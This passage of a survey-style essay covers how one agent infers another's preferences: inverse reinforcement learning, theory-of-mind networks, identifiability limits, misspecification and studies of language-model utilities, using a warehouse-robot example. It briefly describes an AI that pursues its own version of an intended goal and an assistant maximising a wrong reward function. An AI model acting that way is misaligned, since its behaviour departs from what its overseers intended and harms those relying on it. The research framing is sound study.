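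In the experiment most like the robot fleet, Rabinowitz and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train three kinds of agents: blind agents, agents that saw a 5-by-5 patch but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. They trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others, which differed only in the random seeds used in training. ToMnet could identify an agent's kind from its past episodes and predict where the agent would go.

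It also found a difference the researchers hadn't known about. Some of the sighted agents without memory explored by following the wall on their right, and others followed the wall on their left. These agents shared a design and a training method, so the difference must have come from some accident of training. A prior learned from a whole population can include both habits, but A's own policy contains only one.

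Like the children who correctly predicted where Maxi would look for his chocolate, ToMnet could also distinguish the information it had from what an agent could see. The researchers sometimes moved an agent's preferred object while the agent was too far away to notice. Although its input included the move, ToMnet still predicted that the agent would go back to the old place. Its predictions treated the limit of the agent's sight as less sharp than it was, and overestimated the effect of distant changes on the agent.

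A prior of this kind needs many examples, and *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists ToMnet's need for a large amount of training data as a limitation. A could not collect enough data by watching one partner, so the robots' maker would have to record many robots at work. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using a single model to predict several types of agent from the viewpoints of several types of observer. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave open how an agent might also use its own way of thinking, which A already has, to model others.

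ToMnet predicts behaviour without having to infer a reward function. In the experiment with four objects, its summary of an agent revealed which object the agent preferred, but it would not give A a numerical value for B's w.

### A prior over reward functions

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) extends IRL to a population of demonstrators. It assumes that each demonstrator has its own reward function, drawn from an unknown distribution that they all share. The method infers the individual reward functions and the distribution together, so observing one demonstrator improves the estimates for the others.

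One version of the method generates many candidate populations. For each, it draws a reward function for every demonstrator and a number for how consistently the demonstrator picks its best action. It then calculates how probable all the observed behaviour would be under those draws. Candidates that make the behaviour more probable get more weight in the final average.

With the fleet, this would help A estimate s, which is difficult because A's estimates of w vary both with real differences between robots and with the error in each estimate. If that error has a standard deviation of 1, the estimates will have a standard deviation of about 1.41 in a fleet with s = 1 and about 1.02 in a fleet with s = 0.2. With only a few robots, A could easily confuse the two fleets. Under *empirical Bayes*, A would pick the single best-fitting s and treat it as certain. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use *hierarchical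 Bayes*, which considers several values of s and weights each by its probability.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their method on small random decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration for each task. It produced better policies than a model that assumed a single reward function for everyone, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. The single-reward model slowly got worse because each new task added another reward function to average with the rest. An A that used the fleet's mean for every robot would have the same problem. The test favoured their method, since they drew the true rewards from a hierarchical distribution of the type it assumes.

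Sampling whole reward functions is practical for small problems but not for a neural network that works from images. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) instead learn good starting parameters for the network. For each task, their method uses a small number of gradient steps to fit a reward network to a few demonstrations, then checks how well the adjusted network explains other demonstrations of the same task. Training changes the starting parameters to improve this result across many tasks.

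The result is a starting point from which a few examples lead quickly to the right reward function. It may describe none of the tasks well, and it is not the reward function that fits them all best on average. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves around a house. Its destination changes from task to task, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people, so a new demonstration only has to show the destination.

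The method has no explicit penalty for moving away from the start, but taking only a few steps has a similar effect. Suppose A starts at w = 2 and measures its error on one observation as (w − 6)²/2. A gradient step of size 0.5 moves the estimate to 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, the same estimate as for a fleet with s = 1. A step of size 0.04 moves it only to 2.16, about the same as with s = 0.2. The step size and the number of steps therefore reflect an implicit assumption about how much robots differ.

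Xu and colleagues report that their method learned rewards from images in two domains with far fewer demonstrations than existing methods needed. The method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a starting point learned from firms with plenty of chargers might be a poor one for a firm with few.

### Shared features and individual weights

A prior is more useful if A knows which parts of it to change. A and B both gain from deliveries and lose from steps and battery drain, and they differ only in how much the battery counts. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, build this division into the model. They write the reward of agent *k* as a product of two lists of numbers:

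R(s,a) = Φ(s,a) · w^k

The list Φ contains features of what happens and is the same for every agent. The list w^k contains the value agent *k* places on each feature. A's values for deliveries, steps and battery units are (10, −1, −2), and the values for a B with w = 6 are (10, −1, −6).

The same division works for a whole trip. *Successor features*, written Ψ, are an agent's expected future total of each feature, with later amounts discounted. Without discounting, they are (1, 5, 2) for the ramp and (1, 9, 1) for the aisle. Multiplying them by B's weights and adding the results gives the earlier scores of −7 for the ramp and −5 for the aisle. If A stored its value function in this form, it could score B's trip with B's weights without relearning the warehouse.

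The method infers both the features and the weights from recordings of several agents. For each agent, it first finds successor features and weights that make the agent's actions probable. It then looks for one set of features consistent with all the agents' successor features, and alternates between the two steps. If the learner also has experience of its own, the same features must also account for its own rewards.

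Adding the learner's own experience clearly improved its predictions when Filos and colleagues tested how well it could predict other drivers' actions at a simulated roundabout. A network that copied the drivers' behaviour was right just over 80% of the time on recordings it had not seen, and the method did about as well without the learner's own experience. Accuracy rose to about 95% when the learner also practised its own driving tasks. Its goals differed from the other drivers', so the gain came from better knowledge of the features they shared. This is good evidence that A's experience can help it model B even when their preferences differ.

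The researchers also checked the inferred rewards by training a new agent on them. A score of 1 means this agent did as well as one trained on the true rewards.

| Method | Roundabout | Coin grid | Fruit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features, recordings only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| GAIL, an earlier method that also infers a reward | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Copying behaviour directly | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

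The results are averages over three runs. The inferred rewards worked well in the roundabout task, but no method did well in the fruit game, where the agent has to learn from raw images. In that game, the new method did no better than copying.

In another test, the learner had to switch to a new goal in the coin grid. It reached the maximum score after one episode, because it only had to find new weights for features it already knew. An imitation method used for comparison needed 100 episodes on some of the goals. However, the learner could see its own rewards, while A sees only B's choices, so finding B's weights would probably take longer.

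Filos and colleagues also need to know which agent made each recording, so that they can give each agent its own weights. This can be hard when the robots look identical. If A mixes up B's trips with those of a robot with w = 2, it may infer a battery weight that neither B nor the other robot has.

*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) assumes that everyone shares a task reward as well as the features, and that each strategy adds its own reward. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush to the net and others wait for their opponent to make a mistake. For the robots, the shared reward might be 10 points per delivery, minus 1 per step and 2 per unit of battery. B's own reward would then subtract another 4 points per unit of battery.

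The method uses one network for the shared reward and another for each combined reward. It penalises differences between the rewards the networks output, whereas Kuhn and colleagues penalise differences between parameters. It therefore limits differences in preferences directly, which is what A needs. Chen, Paleja and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks and a real table-tennis robot, and report that the shared reward it recovered correlated highly with the true one. They assume that all demonstrators put the task ahead of their personal style, which is plausible for delivery robots but would not hold for a B that spent half its day mapping the building.

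*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that first learns a shared measure of how well each option serves each value, such as efficiency or sustainability. It learns this measure from experts' comparisons of options, one value at a time. It then uses each agent's own choices to learn how much weight that agent gives each value.

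In the paper's example, a driver can go through the city or take the highway:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total at weights 2 and 1 | Total at weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

The paper gives the driver a weight of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability. The driver still takes the highway, the less efficient route, because it saves so much fuel. A driver with weights of 3 and 1 would go through the city. An observer that knew only which value mattered most to each driver would predict the same route for both. The ratio between the weights also depends on the units, so it would be different for the same driver if the experts had measured fuel in units half as large.

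This approach assumes that all agents understand the values in much the same way. The paper acknowledges that they may not. For example, one person may think fairness means balanced give and take, while another thinks it means dividing work equally. The approach also excludes agents that prefer less of a value.

A mistake in the shared part can look like a difference in individual weights. In the earlier example of the worn motor, B has the same w as A, 2, but prefers the aisle by 2 points because the ramp drains 4 units instead of 2. If A assumes that the ramp drains 2 units for every robot, it has to set B's w to 6 to explain that preference. A will then mispredict B's choices on level ground, where the worn motor makes no difference. Given a choice between 6 steps with 2 units of drain and 9 steps with 1 unit, B will take the shorter route, but A will predict the longer one.

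### Inferring preferences that nobody has observed

All these methods start from behaviour, but B may face a situation that no robot in the fleet has met. De Font-Reaulx discusses this problem for people in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). He prefers not to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had an opportunity to show it. He is equally confident that a stranger shares this preference, because a scorpion threatens things the stranger almost certainly cares about, such as health.

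He doubts that population data can solve the problem in general. A music service can predict whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band from the tastes of similar listeners. But many choices depend on personal circumstances that few other people share, and an unprecedented event has no earlier cases to learn from. The same limits apply to a prior learned from a fleet.

His proposal is to infer values from other values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu. In his view, ordinary IRL would be likely to treat vaccination as rewarding in itself and stop there. It would have no way to represent that she values one thing for the sake of another. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about.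 For a single other outcome *x*, his formula simplifies to:

V(o) = r(o) + [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 100 points to Miriam, and she believes that the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%. Being vaccinated is then worth 100 × 0.06 = 6 points to her, even if she gets nothing from the vaccination itself. If she learned that she was immune, the value of being vaccinated would fall to zero, but an observer that had recorded only the 6 points would still expect her to get vaccinated.

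De Font-Reaulx makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. The inference also requires knowing what the person believes. If Miriam wrongly thinks the vaccine is useless, an observer that uses the true probabilities will predict the wrong choice.

For B, the method could explain where a battery weight of 6 comes from. Suppose B loses 60 points for a missed order, and each unit of drain raises the chance of missing one by 10 percentage points. B then loses an average of 6 points per unit. If B's owner installs more chargers and the risk falls to 2 percentage points per unit, the average loss falls to 1.2 points and B will start taking the ramp. A could predict this change before any robot had used the new chargers.

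B's owner may instead have written the 6 points directly into B's reward function. In that case, B will keep to the aisle even after the chargers arrive, until the owner changes the reward. Before the chargers arrive, the two versions of B make the same trips.

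## What observed behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

The two versions of B make the same trips because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. This happens even at the junction. Until now both robots have lost 1 point per step, but B's owner may have chosen that cost too. If B loses *c* points per step, it scores the ramp at 10 − 5c − 2w and the aisle at 10 − 9c − w. The ramp is better by 4c − w points, so B takes the aisle if

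w > 4c

When A sees B take the aisle, it can infer this inequality and nothing more. B may lose a lot from battery drain, with w = 6 and c = 1. Or it may be in no hurry, with c = 0.2 and the same w as A, 2. These two explanations agree at the junction but not elsewhere:

| Choice | Battery costs a lot (c = 1, w = 6) | Time costs little (c = 0.2, w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp or aisle | Aisle | Aisle |
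| Drive 8 extra steps to save 1 battery unit | No: costs 8, saves 6 | Yes: costs 1.6, saves 2 |
| Accept an optional delivery of 20 steps and 1 unit | No: 10 − 20 − 6 = −16 | Yes: 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 |

A could learn more by watching B choose between other routes. If B drives five extra steps to save a battery unit but refuses to drive six, w/c is between 5 and 6. That ratio is enough to predict which route B takes to a customer, but not to tell whether B has c = 1 and w = 5.5 or c = 0.4 and w = 2.2. To find that out, A would have to watch B accept or decline deliveries, because B then weighs its costs against the 10 points.

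### Reward functions with the same optimal behaviour

If A does not know what B earns for a delivery, even those choices do not determine the scale of B's rewards. A robot with 10 points per delivery, c = 1 and w = 5.5 always makes the same choices as one with 20 points, c = 2 and w = 11, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is optimal. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

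Reward can also move from one moment to another without any effect on behaviour. Let Φ be a function that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward r for going from situation s to situation s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called *potential shaping*. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Ng and colleagues (1999) with showing that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

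Suppose the ramp has a landing halfway up, Φ is 10 on the landing and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Under the new reward function, B gains 9 extra points for driving onto the landing and loses 10 for driving off. If B drives off one step later, the discounted loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two changes cancel. Waiting on the landing doesn't help B either, because it loses 1 point for each step it waits. An observer could therefore believe that B enjoys reaching the landing and hates leaving it, and no trip would contradict this.

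Cao and colleagues work out how much remains unknown when an observer has watched a softmax agent for so long that it knows the agent's policy exactly. They write π(a|s) for the probability of each action, and λ for how random the agent's choices are. For any function v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′) after action a)

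The observer can choose v freely. In a building with 100 squares and four actions per square, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per square, or 300 numbers. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one per square, because B's choice depends on the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and its behaviour reveals only how these sums compare across actions.

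### Other discount factors and other buildings

An observer can separate the two parts of the sum if something changes how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.5 in the landing example, the gain of 9 is still immediate but the loss of 10 is worth only 5. A robot with the shaped reward would gain 4 points from crossing the landing and might make a detour to do so, while a robot with the original reward would not.

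Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two softmax agents with the same reward function can be enough to identify that function, up to a constant added to every reward. The agents must differ enough in their discount factors or in how their environments respond to actions. The constant doesn't affect the behaviour of an agent that acts indefinitely, but it would matter for the robots' separate trips, because adding a constant to each step's reward changes c.

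Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition an observer can check. For each action *a*, let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities between states, and let I be the identity matrix. They place I − γ₁T¹_a for the first agent next to I − γ₂T²_a for the second, and stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations the observer has for 2n unknowns, the value of each state to each agent. One unknown always remains because the constant can't be determined.

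The condition is easier to meet if the observer knows which features the reward depends on, for example if A knows that only deliveries, steps and battery drain count. But Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. B might gain 5 points whenever it rains, and its choices would not reveal this because they don't affect the rain. A could still predict B's routes but could not tell how well B was doing.

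A different building doesn't always help. These theorems assume that a reward depends on the state and the action, but not on where the action leads. If B gets its extra 9 points for reaching the landing, they cancel in every building with the same γ. If B gets them for driving forward at the foot of the ramp, it would still get them in a building where driving forward leads somewhere else, but without the loss that cancelled them.

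The theorems also assume that both agents have the same reward function. A could satisfy the rank condition by using its own trips as the second set of observations, but that would assume B shares its reward function, which is what A is trying to find out. A can partly check its assumptions, because at least one must be wrong if no reward function fits both agents. Watching B itself in two buildings is safer, provided its owner doesn't change its rewards in between.

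Watching an agent that has a deadline can sometimes replace watching it in a second building. Near the end of its shift, the agent has less future to consider, so its choices change even though its rewards do not. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify the reward function up to a constant if the observer knows what the agent receives at the end. For example, a shift of d + 1 moves is long enough if the building has no randomness and the agent can wait at its starting point and reach every square within d moves. The observer still has to watch many such shifts to learn how the agent acts at each stage.

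An observer that can design the environment learns much faster. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer free to choose how the environment responds to actions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as possible. Suppose A knows that B's w/c is between 0 and 16 and can offer B detours of any length that save one battery unit. If the true ratio is 5.5, B refuses 8 extra steps, accepts 4, refuses 6 and accepts 5. These four tests narrow the width of the range from 16 to 1, and each further test would halve it. A would still not know the scale of c and w.

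### When an inferred reward remains valid

A can predict B in a new building without knowing B's exact reward function, as long as every reward function that fits the observations leads to an optimal policy there. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which observations from two environments guarantee this for a third, even if the reward function is not identifiable. In the warehouse, knowing w/c is enough if the new building changes only the routes, but not if robots there may decline deliveries.

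A change in the discount factor is more dangerous. An observer that had inferred the shaped reward at γ = 0.9 would predict B perfectly, but would wrongly expect B to detour over the landing once its owner changed γ to 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that inference is not robust to a wrong discount factor if behaviour cannot reveal potential shaping.

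A similar problem arises when the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose the ramp is blocked on one trip in ten, and B loses 10 points whenever it finds the ramp blocked. A reward function that instead takes away 1 point for every attempt gives the same average loss, so B would behave identically under it. If a cleaning crew starts blocking the ramp on half of all trips, the average loss per attempt rises to 5 points under the first reward function but stays at 1 under the second.

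*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests what happens when the observer does not know the agents' discount factors. In a toy environment with only two agents, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had its own reward function that reproduced the agents' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions transferred poorly to new tasks. When the researchers used the full set of agents in each environment, only the true discount factors worked. Observing two agents can therefore be enough to identify a reward function if the observer knows their discount factors, but may leave many candidates if it doesn't.

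### A preference or a mistake

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its rewards into actions. But B may take the aisle because an outdated map shows the ramp as closed. If A assumes that B's map is accurate, it will infer that w > 4c from B's mistake.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and a bias called *hyperbolic discounting*. The agent multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, valued at $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, valued at $3.23. When the 30th day comes, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

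In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose the donuts are worth 10 to her and are 3 steps away, while the café is worth 16 and is 5 steps away, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps. When she sets out, she prefers the café, at 16/6 = 2.67, to the donuts, at 10/4 = 2.5. At the door of the donut shop, she prefers the donuts, at 10, to the café, at 16/3 = 5.33. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café. An observer that assumes good planning would conclude that Alice prefers donuts, even though a good planner who preferred donuts would have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started.

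The method uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of preferences, beliefs, biases and randomness. In one test, the agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as random.

Evans and colleagues compared the method's results with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Agreement was better when other participants explained single trips in their own words. Their three leading explanations were the same as the method's. But people's guesses about an invented agent are a weak standard for accuracy, and Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative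 is a priority. The method also works only if its designers include the right kind of mistake. It could be used to attribute B's detour to the outdated map only if they had allowed for false beliefs about the ramp.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer that makes no assumptions about which mistakes are possible. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and for every reward function there is some planner that produces it. If B always takes the aisle, for example, all of these explanations fit:

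| What B's reward function favours | How B's planner chooses |
|---|---|
| Saving battery | The route with the highest score |
| Draining the battery | The route with the lowest score |
| Nothing | The aisle, whatever the rewards are |
| Taking the aisle, for its own sake | The action with the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding the aisle | The action with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation is not the simplest, although most people would choose it and might say that it is. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate B's whole policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy. The last three explanations in the table are always among the shortest because they need little more than the policy. For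 example, "Whatever B does, it does regardless of reward" adds only a few lines of code to a description of what B does. The second explanation is about as short as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the rewards and the planner.

Watching B in more buildings does not necessarily help, because the same tricks work on a longer policy. An assistant that maximises the wrong reward function could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, an observer cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

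Their argument has some limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, defined by how briefly it can express operations such as reversing a sign. They also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation of a human is much longer than the policy alone, because it has to specify every bias and its strength.

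That last step is weaker for robots. B's planner is software that its makers wrote, and it may be short. A may even run the same software, and could then use its own planner as a model of B's and reject the explanation that B picks the lowest-scoring route. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because it defines what counts as roughly rational behaviour and cannot be learned from the observations. They think people share such assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about what others want. A's assumption rests on what A knows about the factory, and it would still not determine c or w.

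### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

In practice, an observer usually assumes one of a few standard planners. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate examine three: an agent that always acts optimally, one that chooses by softmax, and one that also values keeping its future choices varied. For each, they determine exactly which departures from the assumed behaviour lead the observer to infer a wrong reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that a very mild departure can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function.

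For example, suppose A assumes, as before, that robots at the junction choose the ramp over the aisle with odds of e^(4−w) to 1. If B takes the ramp on one trip in 10,000, A infers that w is about 13.2. If a traffic controller also sends B up the ramp occasionally, raising the total to one trip in 100, A infers that w is about 8.6. The controller changes B's behaviour on fewer than 1% of trips but lowers A's estimate by about a third.

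These results are about assumptions, so they apply to every algorithm that makes those assumptions. Better assumptions might help, but a better algorithm or more computing power would not. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors were smaller when the models were less wrong.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

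An observer that knows an agent's rewards may still be unable to predict its choices, because they also depend on what the agent believes its actions will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an agent's observed behaviour narrows down what it might do in conditions where nobody has observed it. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting rewards. It assumes that the agent does what it expects to work best, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the conditions where it was observed.

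Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that level naturally, but they may have differed from the others in ways nobody recorded. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit the data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, or predict which treatment it will choose.

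Their theorem implies that, in this simple case, an observer can rule out one treatment in favour of another only if two shares add up to more than 1: the share of patients on the better treatment who had the relevant blood pressure and got well, and the share on the worse treatment who had that blood pressure and did not get well. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. Neither share can be larger than the proportion of patients who had that blood pressure, so the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the patients in the old data met this new condition. If 40% did, the sum could be at most 0.8.

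If B's owner began to give it only heavy parcels, and B had carried heavy parcels on fewer than half of its recorded trips on each route, A could not rule out either route from those records. Observations from several environments can narrow the range, as can knowledge of what causes what, such as that a parcel's weight is unrelated to the state of the ramp. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, it cannot rule anything out. These are worst-case limits, which allow for every model of the world that fits the data, including ones that no real training process would produce.

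Bellot and colleagues also give their observer access to the rewards, which A lacks. They consider an AI that pursues its own version of the intended goal, and the observer cannot measure that version. If the observer can assume that it is closely linked to the intended goal, the observer can still narrow down what the AI might prefer. If the observer cannot assume any link, the AI's behaviour places no limit on its preferences in the new conditions. A is in that position with B unless it can justify assuming that B's rewards resemble its own.

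### What a learner reveals

B may also still be learning while A watches it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares what an observer can infer from such an agent's actions under two assumptions about how it learns.

A *no-regret* learner may start badly, but its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. Observing it is guaranteed to reveal little more than its preferred action in each state. The proof uses an agent that always takes the same action. Suppose B always takes the aisle. B has no regret whether the aisle is worth 1 and the ramp 0, or both are worth 0.5. These two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so any estimate must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. Observing more trips along the aisle cannot reduce this error.

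If A only needs to predict B's best action, the problem is easy. A can predict that B will do what it did the last time it was in the same state, and A's total loss will exceed B's own by no more than a fixed amount. But this would not help A predict B's second choice if someone closed the aisle. A no-regret learner that often tried other routes might still reveal a lot about its preferences. The impossibility result shows only that being no-regret does not guarantee this.

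A *Boltzmann-rational* learner chooses by softmax, so it never stops taking worse actions, and an observer can infer how much worse each action is from how often the learner takes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's own estimates converge to the truth, an observer can use these frequencies to estimate the value of every action, with an average error that shrinks over time. They only conjecture that an observer can also learn to predict the learner's action probabilities with a similar guarantee.

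The observer must know β, which measures how strongly the learner's choices respond to differences in value. A assumed that β was 1 when it earlier estimated w = 4.85 for a B that took the ramp on three trips out of ten. The same trips give 4.42 at β = 2 and 5.69 at β = 0.5. The observer also needs a normalisation, in this case the sum of the values. The guarantee weakens as the learner takes its least likely action more rarely, and the estimates of 8.6 and 13.2 for w came from such rare actions. A learns how strong B's preferences are from B's worse choices, so it learns less as B makes fewer of them.

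### Choosing among the reward functions that fit

A can always select one of the reward functions that fit B's behaviour by adding its own preferences to the calculation, as EMOTE does. But the selection is only as good as the reason to believe A and B are alike, and that reason cannot come from B's behaviour.

Suppose A begins by thinking that c = 0.2 and w = 2 is 20 times as likely as c = 1 and w = 6, because A's own w is 2. If B always takes its best route, both explanations predict with certainty that it will take the aisle, so by Bayes' rule no number of trips through the junction will change that ratio. In the fleet calculation, more observations eventually corrected even a narrow prior because each one was evidence for a particular value of w.

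Assuming that B's preferences are close to its own does not give A a single answer either. A has c = 1 and w = 2. It can explain why B takes the aisle by keeping c at 1 and raising w above 4, or by keeping w at 2 and lowering c below 0.5. Both explanations change one number by a factor of more than two, so choosing between them requires knowing which number owners usually change.

A long history of agreement between the robots would not help much. If both had taken the ramp every day for a year, A could infer only that B's w is less than 4c. B could have c = 1 and w = 2, c = 1 and w = 3.9, or c = 3 and w = 10. A would have to get the missing evidence elsewhere, such as from B's owner or the factory's records. If those records show that every robot leaves the factory with c = 1 and that owners can change only w, A can conclude that B's w is above 4 after seeing B choose the aisle once.

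## Whether systems of the same origin have the same preferences

Without the factory's records, A has only the fact that B came from the same factory, which is much weaker evidence. Two robots can share an origin in many ways, most of which have little bearing on w.

### What two systems can have in common

| What A and B have in common | What it makes similar | Bearing on B's w |
|---|---|---|
| Body | How much battery a route drains, what causes damage | None |
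| Network architecture | Which inputs the network accepts, what it can represent | None |
| Starting weights | Arbitrary habits, such as how the robot breaks ties | Little |
| Training data | What the robot knows about the warehouse | Little, unless it learned its preferences from the data |
| Reward function | What training pushes the robot to pursue | Fixes w |
| Later experience | Whatever updates have changed since delivery | Depends on whether the updates changed the reward |

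Owners can set different values of w in identical robots, and a wheeled robot and a legged one could both have w = 2. A common chassis, the easiest similarity to see, is therefore only indirect evidence about preferences. It is some evidence because a maker that reuses a chassis may also reuse its default reward function.

Nobody writes down a w for a language model. A developer first trains a network to predict a huge amount of text, which produces a *base model*. Further training on example answers and judgements of answers, called *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant. Both stages can shape the assistant's preferences, so training data matter far more for language models than for the robots.

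### How robots from one factory come to differ

Owners give their robots different tasks and change the reward function to suit them. Suppose each owner has an independent 10% chance of changing w each year. After three years, the probability that neither A's owner nor B's has changed it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. An update that the maker sends to the whole fleet changes both robots in the same way, but if B installs it tonight and A installs it next week, the two differ in the meantime. A would learn more about B's preferences from B's software version and the date of its last settings change than from its serial number.

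Wear can also change which route a robot prefers, as with B's worn motor. But robots of the same age and workload may wear at about the same rate, so their preferences may stay similar.

Random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, can also make two robots behave differently. The agents that ToMnet observed followed different walls for this reason. Seeds can also affect the value a robot learns to assign to each route. Suppose that B has w = 2, like A, but happened to get stuck on its first trip up the ramp and learned to score the ramp at −3. The aisle scores −1, so B takes the aisle. Since B always chooses the higher score, it never tries the ramp again and can't correct its estimate. A would be right about B's reward function but predict the wrong route. If A wanted to help B, it should still treat the ramp as the better route for B.

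### Agreement between language models

Researchers can compare language models' preferences fairly easily by asking them all the same questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had each model choose between two outcomes at a time and presented each pair in both orders.

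From these choices they estimated a utility for every outcome. They treated the utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the two means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The largest models were consistent enough for this to make sense. In fewer than 1% of sampled triples did they prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

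Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' utilities and found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even across developers. They suspect the cause is pre-training on overlapping data, but they did not test this by varying the data.

If capable models from rival companies share most preferences, then agreement between two models from the same company is only weak evidence that common origin matters. To show that it does, a researcher has to find that related models agree more than unrelated ones.

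The models also agree less on how strongly they prefer one thing to another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences in portfolio choices from the scores a model gives the options before it names one. The estimates differ by nearly a factor of four across model families. In the warehouse, all robots might agree that delivering is better than not delivering and that less battery drain is better than more. But A needs to know how many steps B would walk to save a unit of battery, and a factor of four separates w = 2 from w = 8, which lie on opposite sides of the threshold at the junction.

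### The same model doing different jobs

Some critics doubt that a language model has a single set of preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the utility measurements with five models and 50 outcomes, but varied the task during which the model made its choice. In one condition the model got only the question, as in the earlier work. In the others it had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

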